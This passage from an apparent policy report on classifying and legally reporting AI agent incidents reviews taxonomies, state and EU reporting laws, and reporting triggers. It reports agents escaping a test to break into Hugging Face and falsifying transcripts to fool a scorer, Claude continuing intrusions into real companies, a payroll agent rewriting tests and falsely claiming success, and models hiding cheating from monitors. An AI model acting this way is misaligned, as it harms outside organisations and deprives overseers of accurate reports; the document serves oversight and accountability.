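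The GMF (goals, methods and failures) taxonomy deals with technical causes. An annotator records what the system was for, which technology it used and what probably went wrong inside it. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) left the list of causes open in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, so specification gaming could be added. The cause is hard to know, however. When experts labeled the first 41 incidents, they assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes to each and marked slightly more than half of all their labels "potential" rather than "known".

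CSET's framework describes harm and requires a clear chain of events leading to it from the AI system's behavior. An agent acting unprompted meets this requirement as easily as one following orders, so the framework does not distinguish between them. It does separate tangible harm, such as the employees' missing overtime pay, from intangible harm, such as the customer's loss of trust in the agent's reports. Hoffmann and Frase warn that reasonable people often disagree about intangible harm, which makes it a poor basis for classifying deception.

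Only the MIT causal taxonomy can readily classify an agent that acts unprompted. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, collects more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and classifies each by entity (AI, human or other), intent and timing (before or after deployment). A risk counts as intentional if it is the expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and this can apply to software without any claim about what the software feels or wants. A companion list of risk domains includes one for AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones, for instance through deception or reward hacking (another name for specification gaming), and another for risks that arise when several agents interact.

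These categories identify misbehavior as a class but do little to distinguish between kinds of misbehavior. The payroll agent, the agents at Hugging Face and the gym booking assistant would all be classified as "AI", probably as "intentional", and would differ mainly in timing. MIT's researchers also designed the categories for risks, and Sidhu and colleagues leave open how well such categories fit records of past incidents.

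The AI Incident Database offers the CSET, GMF and MIT taxonomies (*List of taxonomies*). According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. This is a reason to be cautious about adopting an elaborate scheme.

### Motive and conduct

Someone can classify an incident as an AI system pursuing its own goals only if they know what those goals were. The terms "deception" and "loss of control", which also appear in some of the new laws, are hard to apply for much the same reason.

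The payroll agent may have reported that the repair was complete in order to hide the altered test. It may also have lost track of what it had changed, or have learned in training that jobs end with a report of success. Its report would read the same in each case. The best evidence is the agent's recorded reasoning, if the developer keeps it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a test of an OpenAI agent whose reasoning plainly contained a plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. The paper also cites a finding from that research that penalizing models for such reasoning can lead them to hide the behavior, so a clean transcript does not rule out deception. Reading transcripts also takes time. The fullest account of why agents broke into Hugging Face appeared more than six weeks after the break-in began, and producing it required access to OpenAI's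 premises.

Loss of control has no clear starting point. When OpenAI's responders shut down the package service in early July, the event could be classified as a loss of control or as control working as intended. Anyone filing a report then could not have known that agents would be back on the internet within days.

There are still good reasons to classify by motive. A model that hid its changes because it expected a check will probably do so again wherever it expects one, and everyone who runs the model needs to know. If it merely lost track of its work, better record-keeping may be enough. A list of acts also misses incidents that only the motive distinguishes from ordinary failures, such as when a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills and the only visible sign is a low score.

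But classifying incidents by motive in effect lets the developer decide the classification, since usually only the developer has the transcripts, and it has an incentive to prefer the milder reading. Google and Anthropic may both have been right about their own cases, but the companies their models broke into could not check. Victims would often be unable to classify an incident themselves. RubyGems, for example, had no way to know what the senders of the packages intended.

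The alternative is to classify incidents by conduct that can be checked against a record. Such conduct includes crossing an access boundary, making a false statement about the system's own work, altering a record, and resisting an instruction to stop. Server logs show an intrusion regardless of who caused it, so victims, customers and developers can all use the same labels. These labels also let a company report a fact, such as "altered a record", without coming as close to admitting guilt as it would with "deceived its users".

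Applying conduct labels requires knowing what the system was allowed to do, which is often unclear. Breaking into a computer is the goal of a cybersecurity test, so a command that is permitted on one machine may be an intrusion on another. In ordinary use, many people never specify what their agent may do. The labels also cover many trivial errors, because language models often get things wrong. It would help to count a false statement only if it concerns the system's own actions or results and contradicts the record of them. The scheme would then include a claim that a test passed when the log shows it failed, but not an ordinary error such as giving a user the wrong date for a battle.

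On balance, the AI system's conduct is a better basis for a first report than its motive, because conduct is what people are likely to know when they file the report. Motive can be added later as a finding, with the evidence for it, once somebody has investigated.

### Three hard cases

An agent that sends out confidential files because of instructions hidden in a web page is under attack, not misbehaving. But the company running it may at first know only that the files were disclosed. It should be able to report the disclosure and mark as unknown whether an outsider directed the agent. If the hidden instructions are found, the case can go to the ordinary security channels, where ATLAS already has a technique for it. Refusing reports until hidden instructions are found would exclude every case in which there are none.

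Ezell and colleagues use a similar example to show why an incident may need more than one label. The developer had not filtered the agent's inputs well enough, and the web page contained malicious text. Both contributed to the incident, and they can be addressed differently. The developer can improve the filter, and whoever runs the agent can keep it away from such sites.

In the Claude and Gemini cases, the developers had asked the models to break in, and mistakes in the test setup exposed real companies to the attacks. A definition based on motive would leave little to report, but one based on conduct would cover these cases because the models entered systems without the owners' permission. The database's exclusion for errors inside testing would not apply, because these errors affected systems outside the tests. An incident report should record the intrusion and list the faulty setup as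 a cause.

The models' conduct also differed in a way that the word "misconfiguration" hides. Gemini stopped once it had identified the companies as real, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that they were real and carried on. The two models had similar instructions and a similar faulty exercise, so this difference is probably the most useful thing another developer could learn from the reports.

The coding agent that fakes its results altered a test, then made a false statement about its work. That conduct is easy to describe, but it fits awkwardly into any definition based on harm. Under the OECD's definition, it became an incident when employees lost pay. If a programmer at another customer had spotted the altered test and thrown the work away, the OECD would class the case as a hazard at most, and the AI Incident Database would probably treat it as a product error. The defect is the same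 in both cases, and the programmer who caught it may be able to describe it far better than the payroll company can.

### Counting an event with hundreds of agents

The Hugging Face intrusion could count as one incident, 41 (one per server) or about 700 (one per agent that joined the attack). Sidhu and colleagues list this counting problem as unsolved. They ask when an incident begins and ends, and whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model is one incident or many.

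The OECD's definition allows for a single incident with many participants, since it covers a "series of events" and its notes mention interactions between AI systems, including agents. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents was narrower. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, objected that it focused on single-agent, single-occurrence failures. They cited the stock market "Flash Crash" of 2010. Automated trading systems reacted to one another and prices collapsed within minutes, so it would be hard to say which system had the incident.

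The AI Incident Database has the most practical rules for counting incidents. It counts reports and incidents separately, so ten articles about one event add ten reports but only one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives totals of more than 750 incidents and over 3,000 reports. By September 2026, incident numbers had reached about 1,700 and report numbers nearly 8,000. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, a coordinated operation can be one incident if the same actors pursued the same objective with the same tools and targets. Editors may add a linked record for a part of the operation that has, for example, its own victim or consequence that people will want to look up. They do not add one for every post or target.

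This would make the whole operation by OpenAI's agents one incident, because the agents shared a message board, a set of tests and a purpose. The incident's record would include the number of agents, 700. The intrusion at Hugging Face and the use of the exposed application at Modal would each have a separate, linked record, because each had a different victim to notify. Claude's six runs would count as three incidents, one for each organization, which is also how Anthropic counted them. A link to Irregular's faulty tests would connect these three incidents to the Gemini case.

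The payroll developer has a different problem, because its agent did the same thing for several unconnected customers. In the database's terminology, such cases are variants, meaning separate events that involve the same system and have substantially similar causes and harms. The developer could describe the fault once and list the other customers' cases as variants, which would show how far the fault had spread without requiring the same report 50 times.

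The totals will not measure safety under any of these rules. Atherton and McGregor warn against comparing counts without a defensible figure for exposure, meaning how much use the incidents came from. Anthropic supplied one for its six runs, which gives a rate of roughly one in 23,500. Without such a figure, a company that searches its old records thoroughly will appear less safe than one that never searches them.

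### A working set of categories

The labels below combine elements that no existing scheme puts together. The scheme starts from conduct and allows several labels per event, as Ezell and colleagues recommend for causes. It also adapts the GMF taxonomy's practice of stating confidence. An event belongs in the scheme if at least one label applies, nobody with the authority to approve the conduct had done so, and no person is known to have wanted the result.

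- **Access:** The system used a computer, account, set of data or communication channel that nobody had authorized it to use.
- **Unapproved action:** It stayed within its access but did something consequential that nobody had asked for, such as deleting a customer's files during a routine cleanup.
- **Gaming:** It satisfied the literal measure of a task while defeating the purpose.
- **False account:** It made a statement about its own actions or results that the record contradicts.
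- **Altered record:** It changed, deleted or invented an entry in a log, test or other record that people or monitoring systems rely on.
- **Failure to stop:** It resisted or ignored an instruction to stop, or carried on after its transcript shows that it had recognized it was out of bounds.

The labels overlap, so reporters should not spend time choosing between them. Rewriting a test, for example, is both gaming and an altered record. Each label is marked "known" if a record establishes the conduct, or "suspected" if the evidence only points that way. Outside direction, contributing causes and motive have separate entries, each marked "known", "suspected" or "unknown". In a first report, "unknown" will often be the correct choice. Harm also has its own entry, marked "actual", "near", "none" or "unknown".

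All of these can change as the facts come in. The table shows how the four cases might look at first and after an investigation.

| Case | First report | After investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacked by hidden text | Access (known); outside direction unknown | Outside direction known; case moves to security channels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in a real company's systems | Access (known); faulty test setup suspected as a cause | Access and failure to stop (known); faulty test setup known |
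| Payroll agent | False account (known); altered record (suspected); actual harm | Gaming, false account and altered record (known); motive unknown; other customers' cases listed as variants |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Access (known); motive unknown; number of agents unknown | Access, gaming and altered record (known); motive known, to learn how the scorer worked; one incident with linked records and about 700 agents |

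## What existing laws require developers to report

Whoever classifies an incident also has to find out whether the law requires a report. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents to a public authority. A voluntary scheme cannot replace these duties, but it can collect the many incidents they don't cover. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report even the Hugging Face intrusion. Most of the other incidents of 2026 probably fell outside the state laws, and whether EU law covers them is doubtful or disputed.

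### One definition in three states

California's SB 53 was the first of the three state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 and convened a working group to find another approach, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the new bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The resulting law covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used only inside the company.

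New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. All three laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three define the term identically. An event qualifies if it meets one of four descriptions:

- Somebody accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
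- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also show a material increase in "catastrophic risk", and it does not count if it happens in a test meant to provoke it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things. In the California law, these are giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;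 and evading the control of its developer or user.

The first three descriptions require actual harm, and for loss of control the harm must be physical. An agent that escapes its test environment and breaks into 41 servers without injuring anyone does not meet them. A near miss could qualify only under the fourth description, which covers only deception of the developer. The payroll agent deceived a customer, so the fourth description would not apply even if the agent's false report had done far more damage.

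California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's frontier AI safety law set a shorter ordinary deadline of 72 hours. Illinois also has a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The RAISE Act and most provisions of the Illinois law take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026); Illinois's requirements for safety frameworks and independent audits follow a year later.

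California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, while Illinois's runs from when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one occurred, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. A company in Illinois therefore cannot put off the deadline until it has finished investigating. This difference did not matter for the incidents of summer 2026, because only California's law was in force.

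A report can be very short. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Under the California law, the developer must also state whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model. These rules would not have required OpenAI to mention the impossible tasks or the automated scorer. LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws also do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep.

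These reports also do not reach the people who need the warning. California may pass them to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and the California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts them from public-records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized annual reports, the first by January 1, 2027, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes. None of the three laws requires a developer to notify other developers, customers who run the same model, or the organization the model broke into.

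Members of the public can also report. California's agency must set up a channel for them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and so must the agency in Illinois. RubyGems or the researchers who investigated its attack could use such a channel without proving that the event met the definition, but their report would not require the developer to share what it knows.

### The deception clause and the Hugging Face case

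In July, when little was public beyond the two companies' first statements, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face intrusion met every condition of the deception clause.

They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since the agents had got around their restrictions and tried to pass their developer's test with stolen information. But the agents might also have been using every available means to solve the task. No public information at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

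The exception for evaluations seemed less of an obstacle. The intrusion happened during an evaluation, but as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company, so the exception arguably did not apply.

Catastrophic risk looked hardest to establish. The ability to hack without human help makes a catastrophe more likely, but Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in capability do the same. Nobody was injured and the financial loss was limited, so the harm fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

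The falsified transcripts that Wijk and colleagues described in August provide some of the missing evidence and nearly settle whether there was deception. It is still unclear whether this was the kind of deception the law describes, because the agents said their target was the automated scorer.

OpenAI ran the scorer, so deceiving it can reasonably count as deceiving OpenAI. It is less obvious that a scorer is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring", since it normally just measures how well a model has done. But the agents believed that this one would also check how they had obtained their answers. A scorer that checks for cheating is a kind of monitoring, and even if OpenAI's did not, the agents were at least trying to subvert monitoring they thought was there. The evaluation exception would be of little help here, because OpenAI had not designed the exercise to elicit false records.

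The finding is much weaker evidence that the condition about catastrophic risk was met. The operation, in which about 700 agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody had authorized, resembles two items in California's list of catastrophic conduct. A regulator could argue that the clause requires only increased risk, not deaths. But the clause also requires that the model *deceived* in a manner that demonstrates this risk, and the falsifications were small even though the intrusion was alarming. Unless a regulator may treat the intrusion and the deception as one course of conduct, OpenAI would still have a good argument that it had nothing to report.

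The evidence also came late. OpenAI's investigators connected its agents with Hugging Face on July 20, so a 15-day deadline counted from that date would have expired on August 4. The public learned of the falsified records on August 26. OpenAI had held the transcripts throughout, but somebody had to read them before the company could know that the clause might apply. The Illinois wording would not entirely solve this problem, since somebody would still have to read the transcripts to form a reasonable belief that a model deceived its developer. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting is supposed to produce the information needed to judge an event, so a law should not demand that information as a condition of reporting.

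The answer is simpler for most of the other incidents. Claude and Gemini broke into real companies because people had asked them to break into fictional ones, and neither Anthropic nor Google has described any attempt to deceive the developer. OpenAI's account of the Medicare portal incident doesn't describe one either. That incident involved unauthorized access to a government system and a 29-day delay after OpenAI had documented it, but even with all three in force, the state laws would not have required a report to anyone.

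### What counts as serious in Europe

The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
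- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is broader than the American one because it covers serious property damage even when no one is injured, but narrower because it has no equivalent of the deception clause. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) observes that the definition depends on an incident's outcome, not the risk it posed. A near miss therefore never counts as a serious incident, even if the system's behavior was alarming.

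Two articles impose duties based on this definition. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The provider, the Act's term for roughly what this field calls a developer, must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as partly an "early warning system" that lets authorities spot harmful patterns, although providers don't have to report until harm has occurred.

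The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73 of the AI Act. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for most of them and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, Article 73 has little to apply to. Even then, it would probably not cover the payroll agent, because repairing software that calculates wages does not by itself put an agent on the Act's high-risk list.

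Article 55 of the EU AI Act matters more for the incidents of 2026. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in this category. Providers of these models must document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The duty has applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

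"Without undue delay" sets no fixed number of days. It is also unclear how a definition about AI *systems* applies to a duty about *models*, which are components of systems. The Commission's draft guidance doesn't clarify either point because it covers only Article 73, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

More precise deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act. Signatories promise an initial report within:

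- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the Code. The five-day category is the most useful here because an intrusion can qualify without anyone first estimating the value of the damage. If that category covers the Hugging Face intrusion, and if OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on July 20, the initial report was due by July 25. But the Code cannot extend the Act, so one could still argue that a breach with no serious consequences is not legally a serious incident.

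The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. It states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. That statement makes it easier for a company to report before it knows who was at fault, but it does not settle what happens to the report afterwards.

### Whether the AI Act covers a test

Most of the European argument is about Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they reach the market. Nearly all of the summer's intrusions occurred during internal testing.

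The duties under Article 55 begin once a model is on the market, and OpenAI attributed most of the damage at Hugging Face to a research model that it never released. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the intrusion therefore likely falls outside the reporting rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies the same gap.

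Bastians and Herbosch (2026), by contrast, argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. The simplest argument that it was reportable is that OpenAI used two models, a research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance stresses in *After an AI Broke Into Hugging Face* that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product, available in Europe, whose provider had a duty to report serious incidents. An exemption for models that have not reached the market does not obviously cover it. The same intrusion by the prototype alone would be much harder to bring under the Act. Whether an incident must be reported could therefore depend on which models a developer included in a test, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the incident was.

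Two other arguments could bring the prototype itself under the Act. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models never released to the public may still be covered. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts were unsure how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. Agents attacking a real company's servers are in real-world conditions in the ordinary sense, but the Act defines such testing as something a provider does on purpose, to gather data on how a system performs at its intended task. OpenAI planned a contained test and lost containment, a situation the drafters do not seem to have considered.

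The argument from GPT-5.6 Sol is the strongest of these because it needs no unusual reading of the exemption. But it only establishes that Article 55 applied to the model. Someone would still have to show that stolen credentials and private code amount to serious harm to property, or that the intrusion infringed a right such as the protection of personal data.

### What OpenAI reported, and what the Commission has done

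OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that the company had made no formal report about RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The headline presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, but the article acknowledges that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a vulnerability. Euractiv suggests that the company reads "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

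News reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the Commission about another incident. The company's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, many of them messages to one another. On September 7, The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that the Commission's spokesperson had confirmed receiving a report about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. Both articles seem to be based on the same warning from the Commission, that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", and one may have misunderstood which report the Commission meant.

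Whichever is right, the wiki is a good example of conduct that the law does not handle well. Agents communicated on someone else's site, through a channel nobody had given them, and no one has demonstrated measurable harm. The Next Web found no deadline in the Code that obviously applies. A voluntary scheme's labels for access and unapproved action would easily cover this conduct.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the office's powers, which include ordering corrective measures, asking a provider to withdraw a model from the market in serious cases, and fining a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers can also be fined for supplying incomplete information. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.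 The office has so far preferred informal talks with companies about compliance. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported before August that the office would use its formal powers only where such talks fell short.

In October it used one of those powers. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first such requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, the monitoring of how models are used, and security,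 including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

"Investigation" is a loose term for what had happened by early December. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a formal probe, a finding or a fine.

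Bloomberg's sources also thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. A case on those grounds would test whether developers must assess and contain the risks of unreleased models. It might not settle what they must report or when, so any company deciding soon whether to file a report will probably have to do so without a ruling.

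### Reports from victims, and federal law

Organizations that AI agents break into may have their own reporting duties. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in sectors such as energy, finance and health care to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one occurred. They will also have to report ransom payments within 24 hours. These requirements do not apply until a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026, so the designers of an American scheme would first need to check the rule's current status.

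CIRCIA applies whether or not the intruder was a person, so an attack by a developer's agent could qualify like any other. But the victim has to notice the attack to report it. Two of the three organizations in the Claude case had noticed nothing, and a report from a victim that did notice would describe the intrusion without explaining why an AI system had carried it out. Hugging Face reported its intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The intrusion turned out to come from another company's test.

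Congress had not passed any of the pending bills on frontier AI by early December 2026, so no federal law specifically requires developers to report misbehavior by their models. If Congress does pass one, California's law allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, so developers would not have to file twice. A voluntary scheme could also limit duplicate work by accepting a copy of any state or EU form a developer has already filed and requesting only the missing information.

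### The laws applied to the test cases

The table treats all three state laws and CIRCIA as if they were already in force. "Serious incident" refers to Article 55 and the Code of Practice, because Article 73 would not apply to any of these cases.

| Case | Critical safety incident (California, New York, Illinois) | Serious incident (EU) | Victim's duty under CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Doubtful; deception likely, catastrophic risk hard to show | Disputed; OpenAI reported it | Depends on whether the final rule covers Hugging Face |
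| Claude in Irregular's tests | No; no known deception of Anthropic | Disputed because of the testing exemption; Commission has requested information | Depends on who the three organizations are |
| Gemini in Irregular's tests | No; no known deception of Google | Disputed because of the testing exemption; no damage, according to Google | Depends on who the three companies are |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | No; no known deception of OpenAI | Doubtful; no serious harm established | No; Australian agency |
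| RubyGems | Unlikely; the agents' reasoning is not public | Doubtful; no formal report by mid-September | Depends on whether the final rule covers package registries |
| German-language wiki | Unlikely; no sign of catastrophic risk | Doubtful; no measurable harm, and accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported it | No; not critical infrastructure |
| Gym booking assistant | No; no known deception of the developer | No; harm too slight | No; Australian gym |
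| Payroll agent (hypothetical) | No; it deceived a customer | Unlikely; lost pay would have to amount to serious harm | No; nobody broke in |

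## Setting thresholds and deadlines

A voluntary scheme can ask for more than the law requires, but it still needs a threshold, the condition that makes an event reportable. If the threshold is too high, the scheme will receive reports only of disasters that are already in the news, and if it is too low, staff will have to sort through thousands of reports about agents that took small shortcuts. Any single condition tends to set the threshold too high or too low, so it is better to combine several and give each its own deadline.

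### Four kinds of trigger

Most existing rules use harm as the trigger, so a report is due once somebody has suffered a loss. This covers the Hugging Face intrusion and the payroll employees' missing overtime, and it produces few trivial reports. It can also be precise. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, which include limits such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or a cost of €100,000. But a harm trigger comes too late to prevent the first loss, and developers often can't apply it because they see what the model did but not the damage, which happens on other people's systems. The people who could measure the damage don't know the model's part in it.

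A developer that doesn't want to report can avoid looking for damage or argue that the damage doesn't count. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, carmakers denied that defects existed or affected safety when the US road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on defects they had to hand over. One carmaker later recalled its cars for the same problems the regulator had identified.

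A conduct trigger applies as soon as the system crosses a boundary, for example by entering a computer without authorization or altering a log. It would have caught the OpenAI agents' message board in May. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* suggests that such a trigger is practical. It includes 25 incidents that combined overreach with deception, and 5 in which the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. In none of them did an agent effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, some of OpenAI's agents did falsify parts of their records in July. The trigger also fails where nobody has set a boundary, which is common in ordinary use.

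Developers can game a conduct trigger by giving agents such broad permissions that nothing counts as a violation, or by using exemptions. Some American states used to exempt encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An exemption for "contained" tests would create the same temptation, since a developer could keep calling a test contained after the agents had escaped.

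A third possibility is to require a report when an event changes what experts believe. Arnold and Llerena favor this approach and would include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety measures. Deception and loss of control would be sufficient but not necessary for a report. This trigger works well for the discovery that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents could divide work among themselves. It misses faults that still hurt people but now surprise hardly anyone, such as a coding agent rewriting a test.

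A company can also easily say that it expected the event. Even honest employees can fail to see what is new about it, as when OpenAI's on-call staff learned of the message board in June and advised that the test could continue. Surprise would be easier to check if the scheme compared the event with what the developer had written beforehand. If the developer wrote a test plan assuming that agents could not communicate, and they did, the event would qualify even if the engineers were not surprised.

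The last kind of trigger is repetition, where a report is due when the rate of a behavior rises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run, which contributed to the main model in the intrusion, in which agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code. The trend was worth reporting, though a single search would hardly have been. A repetition trigger misses the first event of its kind, however serious, and events that become more serious without becoming more frequent. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models may find more damaging methods.

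Rates also depend on who measures them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts cheating with an automated monitor that reads each model's reasoning and actions, and it treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. NIST presents its figures as what its current tool detected, not as a statement about how any model behaves. A developer could therefore lower its rate by using a weaker monitor or adding many easy tasks. An honest developer that improves its monitor will seem to have a worse model unless it also runs the new monitor on old transcripts and corrects the earlier figures. Asking models whether they cheated is no substitute for monitoring them. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models in AISI's tests would not admit it.

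### What a reporter can know on the first day

A first report should depend only on what an alert, a log or a complaint can show, and suspicion should be enough. Arnold and Llerena argue against the state laws that a report should not require facts only an investigation can establish, and the same objection applies to a voluntary scheme. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to work out what the agents had done and why, which no engineer could do on the night of an alert. Gomez and colleagues similarly left intent out of their criteria because people sorting new incidents can rarely determine it. They note that countries must report certain outbreaks to the World Health Organization whether the cause is natural or deliberate.

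One drawback of lower thresholds is that staff may have to write reports when they should be containing the incident. Arnold and Llerena would let a developer send a brief notice first and a fuller account once the event is over. They also argue that a law can cover many kinds of events if each report is short, and that it should reserve demanding requirements for the worst events. This approach seems well suited to large developers, but less so to a small company that runs somebody else's agent and has no security team.

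A receiving body that gets too many reports may also overlook the important ones. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent matters, and letting regulators stop requiring reports on types of event once these are well understood.

The most serious objection is that reporting duties discourage testing, since a company that doesn't look for misbehavior has nothing to report. Anthropic found its six runs only because it searched more than 140,000. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for risk assessments and allow companies to submit anonymous, combined figures. A voluntary body can't force anyone to run tests, but it can ask every member how many runs it monitored, to distinguish a developer that found nothing in a million runs from one that never checked.

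### Ten incidents and one set of rules

Gomez and colleagues designed a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and then tried to find out where it would fail. The procedure applies eight criteria to each incident in order. The first two remove incidents that AI did not help to cause or that existing law excludes. The third immediately escalates three kinds of event, even if they harmed nobody: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the removal of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer. The other five cover links to earlier incidents, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses. The result is "escalate", "alert" or "discard".

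The researchers tested the procedure on paper against ten incidents, asking at which step it would have reacted and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied the details of each case to see when the result would change. The procedure escalated five incidents, issued alerts for two and discarded three.

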